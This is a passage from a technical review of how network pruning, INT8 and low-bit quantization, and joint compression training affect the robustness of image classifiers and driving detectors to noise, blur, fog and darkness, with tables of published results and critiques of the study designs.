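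Liebenwein and colleagues then added nine of the benchmark's corruptions to the training images, both before and after pruning, and tested on the others. Pruning now did less harm on corrupted images, but for some of the corruptions left out of training, the prune potential was still clearly lower than on clean images or varied widely between runs. They conclude that a pruned network has enough weights to handle corrupted images if its training prepares it for them. This counts against a simple version of the first prediction, in which too few weights remain for the task. The test is fairly lenient because both sets of corruptions included types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. The researchers advise against any pruning if the data may change unexpectedly in use, as it may for every vehicle on a public road.

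### Losses in driving detection

Cygert and Czyżewski studied the question in street scenes. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, pruned it gradually during training, and tested it on clean images and images with the usual simulated corruptions at medium severity. Each score is the mean of five training runs.

Removing 30 percent of the filters left the clean mAP at exactly 0.352 but lowered the score under blur from 0.049 to 0.037, a loss of about a quarter. Heavier pruning widened the gap. They also trained a second set of detectors with augmentation, which randomly changed the images' colours, turned some of them grey, and added blur or noise. The mAP scores in the last three columns are for this second set:

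| Detector | Clean | Simulated weather | Clean, with augmentation | Noise, with augmentation | Weather, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.352 | 0.152 | 0.367 | 0.194 | 0.258 |
| 80% of weights removed | 0.338 | 0.138 | 0.359 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| 95% of weights removed | 0.323 | 0.115 | 0.326 | 0.064 | 0.226 |
| 50% of filters removed | 0.337 | 0.105 | 0.352 | 0.154 | 0.243 |
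| 70% of filters removed | 0.330 | 0.088 | 0.324 | 0.103 | 0.221 |

Without augmentation, removing 70 percent of the filters lowered the clean score by 6 percent (0.022 in absolute terms) and the score in simulated weather by 42 percent (0.064). An engineer who looked only at clean scores would prefer this detector to the one with 95 percent of its weights removed, although it did clearly worse in bad weather. The scores under noise don't show the effect of pruning here, because they were zero even for the unpruned detector.

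Augmentation mattered more than pruning. In simulated weather, the detector with half its filters scored 0.243 when trained with augmentation, while the unpruned detector trained without it scored 0.152. Augmentation also removed most of the extra loss that pruning caused in bad weather. With augmentation, removing 70 percent of the filters lowered the clean score by 0.043 and the weather score by 0.037, but the score under noise still fell by 0.091, even though the detectors were trained on noise.

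The benchmark's "weather" group includes changes in brightness and contrast as well as snow and fog, and the augmentation also changed brightness and contrast. This overlap accounts for part of the gain in that group, so the scores overstate how well the detectors would handle weather effects missing from their training.

The day-to-night test used real images. Cygert and Czyżewski trained detectors on daytime scenes from EuroCity Persons, a dataset of people in 31 European cities, and tested them on separate day and night images.

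| Detector | Day | Night | Day, with augmentation | Night, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 0.468 | 0.392 | 0.456 | 0.419 |
| 50% of weights removed | 0.462 | 0.396 | 0.453 | 0.417 |
| 95% of weights removed | 0.414 | 0.331 | 0.399 | 0.363 |
| 30% of filters removed | 0.457 | 0.382 | 0.447 | 0.407 |
| 70% of filters removed | 0.431 | 0.340 | 0.418 | 0.381 |

Real darkness widened the gap much less than simulated weather did. Removing 70 percent of the filters lowered the score by 0.037 in daylight and 0.052 at night. With augmentation, the drop was 0.038 in both. Removing half the weights hardly changed the score in any column, but it would save no memory if the software stored a 16-bit position with each remaining weight.

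Class balancing addresses the uneven losses between classes. The most successful version multiplied the training error for each class c by √(t / f_c), where f_c is the share of training images that contain the class and t is a constant. A class that appears in a quarter as many images as another gets twice the weight. With 70 percent of the detector's filters removed, this weighting raised mAP on BDD100K from 0.228 to 0.246; without pruning, mAP rose only from 0.279 to 0.286. Pruned detectors also gained more than unpruned ones on Cityscapes. When Cygert and Czyżewski removed individual network weights instead of filters, balancing helped no more after pruning than before. They applied balancing only to clean images, so it's unknown whether it would also protect rare classes in fog or at night.

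### Studies that found no harm, or a gain

Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, provide the most direct evidence against the claim that pruning reduces robustness. They removed up to 70 percent of weights, filters or channels from trained CIFAR-10 networks, fine-tuned the networks for 40 epochs, and tested them on corrupted images. Mean performance under corruption stayed level or improved after either weight or filter pruning. The only clear loss was in ResNet-164, which did worse once about 60 percent of its channels were pruned.

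Pruning also improved confidence calibration on clean images. Networks pruned by single weights had a lower expected calibration error than the originals at every level of pruning. Networks pruned by filters or channels did as well as the originals or better until roughly half of the filters or channels were gone. On corrupted images, pruning did not make calibration worse, but the corruption itself raised the calibration error more than fivefold at the highest severity.

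These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that pruning substantially improves robustness. In the conclusion, Mitra and colleagues say only that they found no negative effect. Their comparison also favours the pruned networks, which trained for 40 epochs longer than the unpruned ones. Fine-tuning an unpruned network for the same 40 epochs would show how much of the improvement comes from pruning.

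A high pruning ratio can remove little of the whole network. In ResNet-110, Mitra and colleagues removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of the network's three stages. Those blocks hold about 5 percent of the weights in the standard design, so removing 70 percent of the filters in those layers shrinks the whole network by only about 3 percent. Robustness hardly changed, as expected from such a small reduction.

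Diffenderfer and colleagues found actual gains, but only with certain methods. They compared six of them on five CIFAR-10 networks, removing between 50 and 95 percent of the weights, with five training runs for each combination. The methods fall into three groups:

- Fine-tuning and gradual magnitude pruning work as described above. Both reduced robustness, especially when they removed a large share of the weights.
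- Rewinding methods prune the trained network and then repeat most of the training. One version, from research on the "lottery ticket hypothesis", resets the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The other keeps their current values and restarts only the schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the weights. Both moderately improved accuracy on clean and corrupted images.
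- Initialization methods never adjust the size of individual weights. They start with random weights and use the training data to decide which ones to keep. They brought the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy.

The researchers also added wave patterns of different frequencies to the test images. With 80 percent of the weights removed, fine-tuning and gradual pruning raised the error rate by up to 10 percentage points at some frequencies, compared with the unpruned network. Initialization methods lowered it by up to 50 points at some frequencies, so their gains are less likely to depend on the particular corruptions in the benchmark.

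A network can also be sparse from the start of training. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started with some of the connections missing, then removed the weakest ones at regular intervals and added new ones elsewhere. With half its connections missing, a ResNet34 trained this way on small images did better than its dense counterpart on 18 of 19 types of image corruption.

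On ImageNet, Wu and colleagues removed only 10 percent of the connections. The gains were largest for noise, where one method improved accuracy by nearly 25 percent in relative terms at the highest severity. Networks usually score low on such images, so this may amount to only a few percentage points. Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks, by contrast, lost the most on noise. Wu and colleagues attribute their gains to the networks relying more on coarse structure and less on fine detail, which fits the second prediction. However, removing so few connections does little to reduce a vehicle's memory use. At 10 percent sparsity, recording the positions of the remaining weights in a bitmap saves 4 percent of the weight memory, while storing each position as a 16-bit number nearly doubles that memory.

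Newer papers explore ways to improve pruning but don't settle the main disagreement. *SAFE: Finding Sparse and Flat Minima to Improve Pruning* (2025; unrelated to the obstacle detector SAFe) steers training towards weights whose exact values matter less, so that removing some does less damage. Its networks were more accurate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images than networks pruned with an older method, but the comparison doesn't show whether either matched a dense network. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network without 80 percent of its weights withstood deliberate attacks better than a dense network at nearly every attack strength. Deliberate attacks differ from natural conditions such as fog, so this result is only weak evidence about robustness in bad weather.

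### Which differences explain the conflict

The method of pruning and retraining is the best-tested explanation for why pruning sometimes lowers robustness and sometimes raises it. When Diffenderfer and colleagues changed the method but kept the same network, share of weights removed and test images, the effect on robustness went from a loss to a gain. They couldn't say why. Longer training may contribute, since rewinding methods repeat the full training run. This is a weaker explanation for the version that resets the weights, because its final network starts from early values and completes only one full run from there. *Average of Pruning* likewise found that resetting worked better than fine-tuning for detecting unfamiliar images.

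Differences in the amount of pruning explain some of the apparent conflicts between the other results. Fine-tuning was harmful in Diffenderfer and colleagues' tests, and the harm grew with the share of weights removed. Mitra and colleagues also used fine-tuning, but they removed no more than 70 percent of the weights. Removing 70 percent also did fairly little harm in Hooker and colleagues' tests. Scores fell by 1.7 points on clean images, 1.0 to 2.6 points under corruptions without noise, and 3.4 to 4.3 points under noise.

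Cygert and Czyżewski's scores allow a fair comparison of weight and filter pruning, because some of their weight-pruned and filter-pruned detectors scored nearly the same on clean images. In one such pair, trained without augmentation, the detector with 80 percent of its weights removed scored 0.138 in simulated weather, while the one with half its filters removed scored 0.105. In another pair, trained with augmentation, one detector had lost 95 percent of its weights and the other 70 percent of its filters. Their weather scores differed by only 0.005, and under noise the filter-pruned detector was clearly better, at 0.103 compared with 0.064. Filter pruning's disadvantage therefore depends on how the detector is trained. This is useful for vehicles because filter pruning saves memory on ordinary hardware.

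Some evidence suggests that a network's original size affects how well it keeps its robustness when pruned. Diffenderfer and colleagues varied network size within each design and found that initialization methods preserved robustness better under heavy pruning when the original network was larger. This fits with Liebenwein and colleagues' results for WRN16-8, which has about 11 million weights and could lose nearly as many of them on corrupted images as on clean ones, while the much smaller ResNet20 could not. But VGG16 is larger than WRN16-8, and its prune potential fell by 17 percentage points on corrupted images, so size can't be the whole explanation.

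Differences in task are the least tested explanation for the mixed results. Most of the encouraging results come from images of 32 by 32 pixels with 10 or 100 classes, while the clearest losses come from ImageNet and street scenes. Hooker and colleagues found that removing 90 percent of the weights significantly affected 2 of CIFAR-10's 10 classes and 637 of ImageNet's 1,000. They suspect the network has more spare weights on the easier task. These experiments changed both the network and the task, so they can't separate the effects of each. Han and colleagues observe that most pruning methods for LiDAR detectors choose what to remove by weight size, channel statistics or accuracy on clean data, largely without accounting for corrupted data.

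None of these studies applied a rewinding or initialization method to a driving detector. Researchers could test these methods by training one detector with augmentation, pruning it in several ways until all versions have the same score on clean images, and then comparing them in real fog and at night. The comparison should include a dense network that uses the same amount of memory, because a vehicle's computer may have no room for the unpruned network, and the alternative to pruning is then a smaller design. Diffenderfer and colleagues report an encouraging result of this kind, in which a wide ResNet with 96 percent of its weights removed scored 91.2 percent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, over 2 points more than ResNeXt-29, a dense network trained with the same augmentation.

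## What quantization and combined compression do to robustness

Quantizing a network from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts weight memory to a quarter without the sparse storage formats that pruning single weights requires, and it can shrink the feature maps by the same factor. Quantization adds rounding error, which is usually small on clean data. But noise and fog change the numbers inside a network, so an integer format chosen for clean images may work less well in bad conditions.

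### Scale, rounding and clipping

The symmetric form of INT8 quantization turns a number x into an integer q, and q back into an approximation x̂:

s = x_max / 127

q = clip(round(x / s), −127, 127)

x̂ = s · q

Here x_max is the largest absolute value the format has to cover, s is the scale (the size of one step), and "clip" replaces any value beyond the limits with the nearest limit. *V2X-WAM* (2026), a driving system that also uses roadside sensors, compresses those sensors' messages this way. It computes the scales from each message, so x_max always fits the data.

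A network in a vehicle usually has fixed scales instead. The weights don't change after training, so their range is easy to find. The activations, which are the numbers in the feature maps, depend on the image, so engineers use range calibration: they run sample images through the network, record the activations in each layer and choose x_max from them. The simplest choice is the largest recorded value, but a single extreme value then makes every step coarser, so many tools pick a lower limit and accept some clipping.

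Suppose that clean images produced activations between −6 and 6. One quantization step is then 6/127, or about 0.047. If noise causes an activation of 9, the software clips it to 6, which removes a third of its value. If fog shrinks a signal to between −0.3 and 0.3, only 13 of the 255 integers are left to represent it. Rounding error can reach half a step, which is 0.4 percent of an activation of 6 but 8 percent of an activation of 0.3.

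Calibrating on noisy images might widen the range to ±12. The activation of 9 would then fit within the range, but the steps would be twice as large and the foggy signal would have only 7 levels. No single range is best for both conditions. Dynamic quantization avoids having to choose one by computing the activation ranges for each image as it arrives, which takes extra time.

Post-training quantization applies these formulas to a finished network. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding while the network learns. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would get no signal about which way to move a weight. The usual solution is to compute

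x_train = x + sg(x̂ − x),

where sg tells the training software to treat the bracket as a constant. The network then works with the rounded value x̂, while the weight updates ignore the rounding.

### INT8 detectors in noise and blur

Karimov, Imani and Kazakov (2025), in *Quantization Robustness to Input Degradations for Object Detection*, tested five sizes of the detector YOLO12 on COCO. They converted the trained networks to 16-bit numbers (FP16) and to INT8 with fixed ranges calibrated on 1,000 clean photographs. They then degraded the validation images with noise, blur, low contrast or heavy JPEG compression. The scores below are mAP averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than mAP50. The last three columns show the share of its own clean score that each detector lost, first in FP32 and then in INT8.

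| Model | Clean mAP, FP32 | Clean mAP, INT8 | Medium blur | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 0.405 | 0.333 | 13.1% / 13.2% | 24.5% / 29.4% | 59.3% / 60.6% |
| Small | 0.476 | 0.411 | 12.4% / 11.5% | 18.5% / 23.6% | 47.1% / 47.7% |
| Medium | 0.523 | 0.485 | 12.3% / 11.0% | 13.3% / 17.2% | 31.6% / 36.1% |
| Large | 0.535 | 0.508 | 11.6% / 11.7% | 12.0% / 18.4% | 29.7% / 30.0% |
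| Extra-large | 0.551 | 0.520 | 11.9% / 15.1% | 11.1% / 12.5% | 27.2% / 34.7% |

INT8 quantization lowered clean mAP by about 3 to 7 points, and the two smallest models lost the most. It also made every model more sensitive to noise, though in three of the five the difference under medium noise was at most 1.3 percentage points. It had no consistent effect on sensitivity to blur. The small and medium models lost slightly less to blur in INT8 than in FP32, and only the extra-large one lost clearly more. Low contrast and JPEG compression mostly reduced accuracy by less than 2 percent at any precision.

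If clipping caused the extra sensitivity to noise, calibrating on noisy images should reduce it. Karimov and colleagues tried this with 1,000 images, half of them clean and half degraded in the same ways as the test images. It changed almost nothing for the nano and small models. The extra-large model seemed to benefit. Its loss under medium noise fell from 34.7 to 28.1 percent, and its losses in the other conditions also shrank.

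Most of that benefit disappears in the absolute scores. Mixed calibration lowered the extra-large model's clean score from 0.520 to 0.503. Its scores under low noise (0.455) and blur (0.442) were the same with either calibration, so those percentage losses shrank only because the clean score had dropped. Under medium noise, the score did rise, from 0.340 to 0.362, but it remained well below the FP32 version's 0.401.

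Under low noise, mixed calibration increased the medium model's loss from 17.2 to 22.0 percent and cut the large model's from 18.4 to 12.9. These changes are odd because each model scored almost exactly the same with both calibrations on clean images and in the other three conditions, so the low-noise values need a repeat run. The default calibration procedure may discard rare large activations, in which case noisy images would hardly change the quantization range.

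Karimov et al. also tested dynamic 8-bit quantization and reported exactly the same scores as for FP32 for every model and condition. Even FP16 changed the scores in the fourth decimal place, so the 8-bit rounding had probably not taken effect in the layers that matter. These results are therefore little evidence of whether dynamic ranges help.

### A large INT8 network or a small FP16 one

A vehicle's designers have to choose a network for a given amount of memory, so they need more than a comparison between two versions of the same network. YOLO12 has about 9 million weights in its small version, 20 million in medium, 26 million in large and 59 million in extra-large. The scores under blur and noise in this table are calculated from the clean scores and percentage losses, with INT8 calibrated on clean images.

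| Detector | Weight memory | Clean | Medium blur | Low noise | Medium noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, FP32 | 37 MB | 0.476 | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.252 |
| Small, FP16 | 19 MB | 0.476 | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.252 |
| Medium, INT8 | 20 MB | 0.485 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Medium, FP16 | 40 MB | 0.522 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.357 |
| Large, INT8 | 26 MB | 0.508 | 0.448 | 0.414 | 0.356 |
| Large, FP16 | 53 MB | 0.535 | 0.472 | 0.470 | 0.376 |
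| Extra-large, INT8 | 59 MB | 0.520 | 0.442 | 0.455 | 0.340 |

The medium model in INT8 scored about 0.31 under medium noise, compared with 0.25 for the small model in FP32, and its weights take up little more than half as much memory. The small model in FP16 is a fairer comparison, because FP16 halves the memory with almost no loss of accuracy. Both models then take up roughly 20 megabytes. They scored nearly the same on clean images, where the medium INT8 model led by 0.009, but its lead was 0.058 under medium noise.

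The comparison reverses at the top of the size range, where the large model in FP16 beat the extra-large one in INT8 in every column while using slightly less memory. So quantizing a bigger network is not reliably better than using a smaller one at higher precision, even within one family of detectors.

The comparison also leaves out feature maps, and it assumes that the software stores all the weights in 8 bits. The medium INT8 model was also slower than the small FP16 model, taking 6.9 milliseconds per image instead of 3.5 on the desktop graphics card used for the tests. INT8 was slightly slower than FP16 for all five model sizes, although the paper's text reports the largest speed-up for INT8.

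None of this is driving data, and the tests didn't include fog, rain, snow or darkness. The noise results matter most for a camera at night, although Gaussian noise may exaggerate the harm.

### Does the noise result hold for other networks?

In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested a much wider range of networks on a different task, crowd counting. They ran 26 networks in FP32, FP16 and INT8 on four datasets, with 23 corruptions that include rain, snow, haze, low light and dirt on the lens. They calibrated the quantization ranges on clean images and measured robustness as the increase in counting error over the clean error at the same precision. FP16 hardly changed this increase, and INT8 changed it more but in no consistent direction. The extra sensitivity that Karimov and colleagues found may therefore be specific to YOLO12 or to how they converted it.

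Even on clean images, the effect of INT8 was hard to predict. It lowered the counting error in 41 of the 104 combinations of network and dataset. The average error of ZIP-Pico, a very small network, fell from 79.9 to 74.9 people on one dataset but rose from 76.0 to 91.4 on another. A good INT8 result on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that INT8 will work well on another.

Hasan and Peng also measured speed on a Jetson Orin NX, an embedded computer. INT8 networks ran up to 2.3 times as fast as their FP16 versions, but four of the 26 ran slower, by up to 28 percent. In many of the networks, the software had kept some operations in 16 or 32 bits and had to convert numbers back and forth. These networks also save less memory than a full switch from 16 to 8 bits would.

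The most direct test of range calibration in fog comes from *PhysDNet* (2026), a network that removes haze from images. The INT8 version was calibrated on 64 images with a single fog density, β = 0.02, and tested on densities from 0.005 to 0.10. Up to 0.04, the highest density in the training data, INT8 lowered image quality by about 1.5 decibels on average, or about 40 percent more squared error. In denser fog, the INT8 version declined in the same way as the FP32 version, with no sudden failure. This is encouraging for calibration on a narrow set of images, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians an INT8 detector would miss in that fog, because small errors spread across an image may affect detection a little or a lot.

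### Fewer than eight bits

Fewer bits save more memory and leave less room for error. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, measured how robustness changes from 8 bits down to 2. They took four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, applied three methods of quantization-aware training to each, and tested them on the usual 15 corruptions at five severities. These are accuracy scores, in percent, for the method LSQ, which learns the step sizes along with the weights:

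| Bits | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, corrupted | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 76.6 | 40.4 | 71.1 | 32.8 | 72.6 | 33.2 |
| 8 | 77.5 | 40.1 | 71.3 | 31.7 | 72.4 | 32.1 |
| 6 | 77.4 | 40.0 | 71.1 | 31.7 | 72.1 | 31.7 |
| 4 | 77.0 | 39.5 | 70.5 | 31.0 | 70.3 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 69.8 | 29.6 | 66.0 | 26.4 | – | – |

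Training succeeded for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and method at 8 bits. Ten of these 11 networks were more accurate than the 32-bit original on clean images, and all 11 were less accurate on corrupted ones, though only by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Rounding could have caused both changes, but so could the extra training on clean images that the quantized networks received. Training a 32-bit copy for the same extra time would separate the two effects.

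At 2 bits only 3 of the 12 combinations trained successfully. ResNet-50 then lost 6.8 points on clean images and 10.7 on corrupted ones.

Comparing 4 bits with 8 avoids the problem of extra training, since both versions went through the same kind of training. These are ResNet-18's scores, averaged over the three methods:

| Test images | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 71.1 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
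| Gaussian noise | 25.9 | 25.8 | 25.3 |
| Snow | 26.9 | 25.9 | 25.1 |
| Defocus blur | 28.3 | 26.0 | 24.6 |
| Fog | 36.8 | 35.3 | 33.7 |
| Low contrast | 34.3 | 32.9 | 30.5 |

Going from 8 to 4 bits reduced accuracy by 0.9 points on clean images, 0.5 under Gaussian noise, 1.7 in fog and 2.4 at low contrast. Fog and low contrast both weaken the differences between neighbouring areas of an image, which fits the worked example where a shrunken signal has too few levels left. In the YOLO12 study, by contrast, quantization did more harm under noise. The results may differ because quantization-aware training adjusts the ranges and weights to each other, while post-training quantization does not retrain the network. The two studies also used different tasks and networks, and neither tested both kinds of quantization.

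Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise and glass blur harm quantized networks most. But impulse noise was also the worst corruption for the 32-bit ResNet-18, so this ranking mostly reflects how hard the images are. They also found that quantizing to fewer bits made networks more resistant to deliberate attacks, but less resistant to corruption.

An object is harder to track in a vehicle's camera images if its predicted class keeps changing from frame to frame. Xiao et al. therefore also tested sequences of more than 30 frames in which a corruption changes gradually, and counted how often the network's prediction changed between one frame and the next. For ResNet-50 this happened 7.2 percent of the time at 32 bits, about 8 percent at 8 bits, 11 to 14 percent at 4 bits and 21 percent at 2 bits. With LSQ at 4 bits, the prediction changed about 50 percent more often than the original network's,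 even though average accuracy on single corrupted images was less than 1 point lower.

The larger network did better on corrupted images when both networks used about the same amount of memory for weights. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, roughly half as many as ResNet-50, so ResNet-18 in 8 bits and ResNet-50 in 4 bits both need 12 to 13 megabytes. ResNet-50 scored 39.5 percent on corrupted images and ResNet-18 scored 31.7 percent. However, 4-bit weights save memory only on hardware that can work with 4-bit numbers, and ResNet-50 has larger feature maps and needs more computation.

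### Uneven effects on classes

Pruning 90 percent of ResNet-50's weights had significantly changed the relative recall of 637 ImageNet classes in Hooker and colleagues' tests. They ran the same comparison for three kinds of post-training quantization, again with 30 networks for each:

| Version | Clean accuracy | Classes significantly affected | Images with a different most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
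| Original (FP32) | 76.68% | – | – |
| FP16 | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| INT8 with fixed ranges | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |
| INT8 with dynamic ranges | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |

FP16 affected 58 classes, close to the 50 or so expected by chance, so it serves as a rough control. INT8 with fixed ranges affected about 60 more classes than FP16, a real effect but much smaller than that of heavy pruning. The number of changed images, out of 50,000 test images, was only 74 higher for INT8 with fixed ranges than for FP16.

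Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization may be the better choice for sensitive tasks because its harm is less concentrated. The comparison somewhat favours quantization, because INT8 cuts weight memory by 75 percent and pruning can cut it by more. But even 50 percent pruning, which saves less memory than INT8, affected 170 classes. The finding also covers only clean images, since the paper tested only pruned networks on corrupted images. Overall scores can't show whether INT8 spares rare classes in fog or at night.

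### Pruning, clustering and quantization together

Engineers often combine several kinds of compression. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, applied 15 techniques and combinations to three image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2), producing 45 compressed networks per dataset. The individual techniques were pruning half of the weights, INT8 quantization with or without quantization-aware training, and clustering.

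Clustering sorts the weights of a layer into 16 groups and replaces each weight with its group's shared value. The file then stores only a 4-bit group number for each weight and a short table of the 16 values. As with sparse storage, this saves memory during inference only if the software can calculate directly from the group numbers.

The score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption, it divides a compressed network's total error over five severities by the original's, then averages over the 15 corruptions. The original scores 100, and a lower figure is better. On CIFAR-10, 31 of the 45 compressed networks scored 100 or less, so they were at least as accurate on corrupted images as the originals. The share was the same, 69 percent, on the harder CIFAR-100. The table shows some of the techniques, averaged over the three networks:

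| Technique | Size reduction (CIFAR-10) | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 corruption error | CIFAR-100 clean accuracy | CIFAR-100 corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| INT8 after training | 4.1× | 84.2% | 105.5 | 64.4% | 109.0 |
| Pruning | 1.6× | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
| Clustering | 4.6× | 87.6% | 89.6 | 69.7% | 96.5 |
| Quantization-aware training, before INT8 conversion | 2.2× | 88.3% | 88.1 | 72.7% | 94.6 |
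| Quantization-aware training, then INT8 | 4.2× | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |
| Pruning and quantization-aware training, then INT8 | 5.6× | 88.2% | 88.8 | 70.5% | 97.3 |
| All three, then INT8 | 8.3× | 87.1% | 92.1 | 68.6% | 101.2 |

Da Silva and colleagues take the results as a sign that compression can improve robustness, but the cause may be the further training that nearly every technique included, since accuracy on clean images rose as well. On CIFAR-10, average clean error fell with pruning from 14.8 to 11.8 percent, or by about a fifth, while corruption error fell by only 12 percent. If pruning had a special benefit for corrupted images, corruption error should have fallen by the larger proportion.

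The original networks also had plenty of room to improve, since VGG-19 reached only 72 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, where well-trained versions exceed 90. Plain INT8 conversion, apparently the only technique applied without further training, made the networks worse on both datasets. Like Mitra and colleagues' pruning study, this study lacks an uncompressed control network given the same extra training.

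The results show that several kinds of compression can be combined without a large loss of robustness. With all three, the networks were about eight times smaller, and their corruption error stayed near or below that of the originals. This is useful even if the extra training is what kept the error low, because an engineer can do that training too.

Converting a network to INT8 after quantization-aware training cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.3 to 73.5 percent, even though that training is meant to prepare a network for INT8. The same conversion did no harm when pruning came first. The drop seems more likely to come from a mistake in the conversion than from a weakness of the method.

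Ranking by size reduction can also mislead, because a vehicle's memory has to hold the final file, whatever the size of the original. Da Silva and colleagues find no MobileNetV2 version among the best compromises between accuracy, robustness and compression, partly because a network that starts at 13 megabytes gains less from compression than one that starts at 91. But the most accurate compressed network on CIFAR-10 was a MobileNetV2 with 94.3 percent accuracy, which by definition is among the best compromises. It takes up about 2.4 megabytes, while the ResNet-50 with the lowest corruption error takes up about 11 and reaches 92.7 percent accuracy.

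### 3D detectors and the computer in the car

Networks that locate objects in 3D contain parts that image classifiers lack, and some of these are very sensitive to rounding. *FQ-PETR* (2025) converts a family of multi-camera 3D detectors to INT8. These detectors add to the image features a position code that describes where each pixel's line of sight runs through space. Quantizing only this code lowered mAP on nuScenes by up to 11.97 percent in the original design and by 1.42 percent in the paper's redesign.

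Those scores come from nuScenes validation scenes with no added corruption. The position code depends mainly on how the cameras are mounted, so fog should hardly affect its range, but fog would change the image features the code is combined with. One could test whether a 3D detector becomes more fragile in INT8 by running the INT8 and floating-point versions on nuScenes-C, with ranges calibrated once on clean scenes and once on mixed ones.

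The answers of an INT8 network also depend on the processor. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one INT8 version of ResNet-50, with the same scales, on several processors. In FP32, every pair of processors compared gave the same answer on all 1,000 test images. In INT8, two processors gave the same answer on all 1,000 only if they used the same integer routine. Otherwise, they gave the same answer on 958 to 965. The differences arise because the routines round differently when they scale a layer's sums back to 8 bits, although the integer sums themselves are exact.

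Overall accuracy stayed the same, because about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. A robustness score from a laboratory graphics card may still be a fair guide to the vehicle's average performance, but not to what the vehicle will do with a particular image. Shin used clean images, and corruption generally leaves a network less certain, so small rounding differences could change more answers in fog or darkness. If a vehicle runs the same network on two different computers and compares the results to catch faults, some disagreements would come from rounding alone.

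A processor may not use the ranges chosen for it. Qualcomm's Hexagon accelerator, which is built into some automotive chips, ignored the scales that Shin supplied. The network compiled and ran without any errors, but its accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005. It worked correctly when quantized with Qualcomm's own software. Engineers who calibrate on foggy or noisy images would have to use the chip maker's software and then check that the ranges took effect.

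## Training for robustness and small size together

Pruning methods usually rank weights by magnitude, and engineers usually choose the number ranges of an INT8 network using clean images. Neither step accounts for how the network behaves in noise or fog. To get a network that is both small and robust, engineers can train it on corrupted images before compression, after compression, or in a single run that combines training and compression. The combined run is harder to set up, so it is only worthwhile if it produces a better network than doing the steps separately.

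### Why the order of the steps can matter

Suppose the memory has room for only one of two filters. Filter A adds 2 points to a detector's score on clean images and nothing in fog, while filter B adds 1 point on clean images and 6 in fog. Choosing by scores on both kinds of images keeps B, but choosing by clean scores alone keeps A, and later training on foggy images can't bring B back.

A joint objective makes this choice part of the training. Averaged over the training images, it is

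minimise over θ and M: L(f(x; M ⊙ θ), y) + λ · D(f(x; M ⊙ θ), f(x̃; M ⊙ θ)), with at most k ones in M.

Here x is a clean image with label y, x̃ is a corrupted copy, and θ are the weights. M is a mask of zeros and ones that decides which weights stay. L is the ordinary training loss, D measures how much the network's outputs for the two images differ, and λ scales that difference. For a quantized network, the rounded weights replace θ. The limit k covers only weights, so limiting peak memory would need another term for feature maps.

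In principle, the best solution from optimizing for robustness and small size together is at least as good as any result from optimizing for them one after the other, because that result is also a candidate in the joint problem. In practice, training finds only approximate solutions, so joint training can still do worse.

He and Chen (2026), in *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization*, argue that training a network for robustness and then pruning it can fail, and so can the reverse order. Robustness training can look for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. But pruning sets weights or whole channels to zero, which can be a large change, so the network may lose its robustness. Pruning first fixes the network's structure before robustness is considered.

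Their own method trains the full network on original and altered images, freezes the weights, and then learns which of them to keep. It penalises large values of the ratio

r = Z / d, with d = (p₁ − p₂) / 2,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities for the original image and Z is the largest change in any class probability when the image is altered. If p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.2, then d is 0.25, and the top class stays on top as long as every probability changes by less than that. The method also adds random noise to the mask and penalises predictions that depend on the noise, so that small changes to the pruning pattern do little harm.

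On face images, networks with half their weights removed had up to 42 percent higher certified robustness than networks from other methods, and 8 to 27 percent higher than unpruned ones. (Certified robustness measures how many images have a stable prediction supported by a statistical bound.) The images were altered in ways such as broadening a smile, and the training data included images with such changes, so the result is little evidence of robustness to fog on a road. An earlier method, from *Adversarial Robust Model Compression Using In-Train Pruning* (2021), also learned its pruning mask during training, but it was designed to resist deliberate attacks.

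*Recti-Q* (2026) points out that joint training methods such as robust quantization-aware training and robust distillation typically need the full training data and expensive retraining. A company that buys a finished network may have neither the data nor the budget. *Recti-Q* therefore repairs a quantized network after training and leaves its weights frozen.

### Pruning, rounding and augmentation in one run

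Varghese, Hümmer and colleagues tested joint training on street scenes in *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness*, a chapter of *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving*, edited by Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben (2022). They call their method hybrid corruption-robustness focused compression (HCRC). They applied it to DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone, using Cityscapes and Sim KI-A, a set of computer-generated street scenes. The training works as follows:

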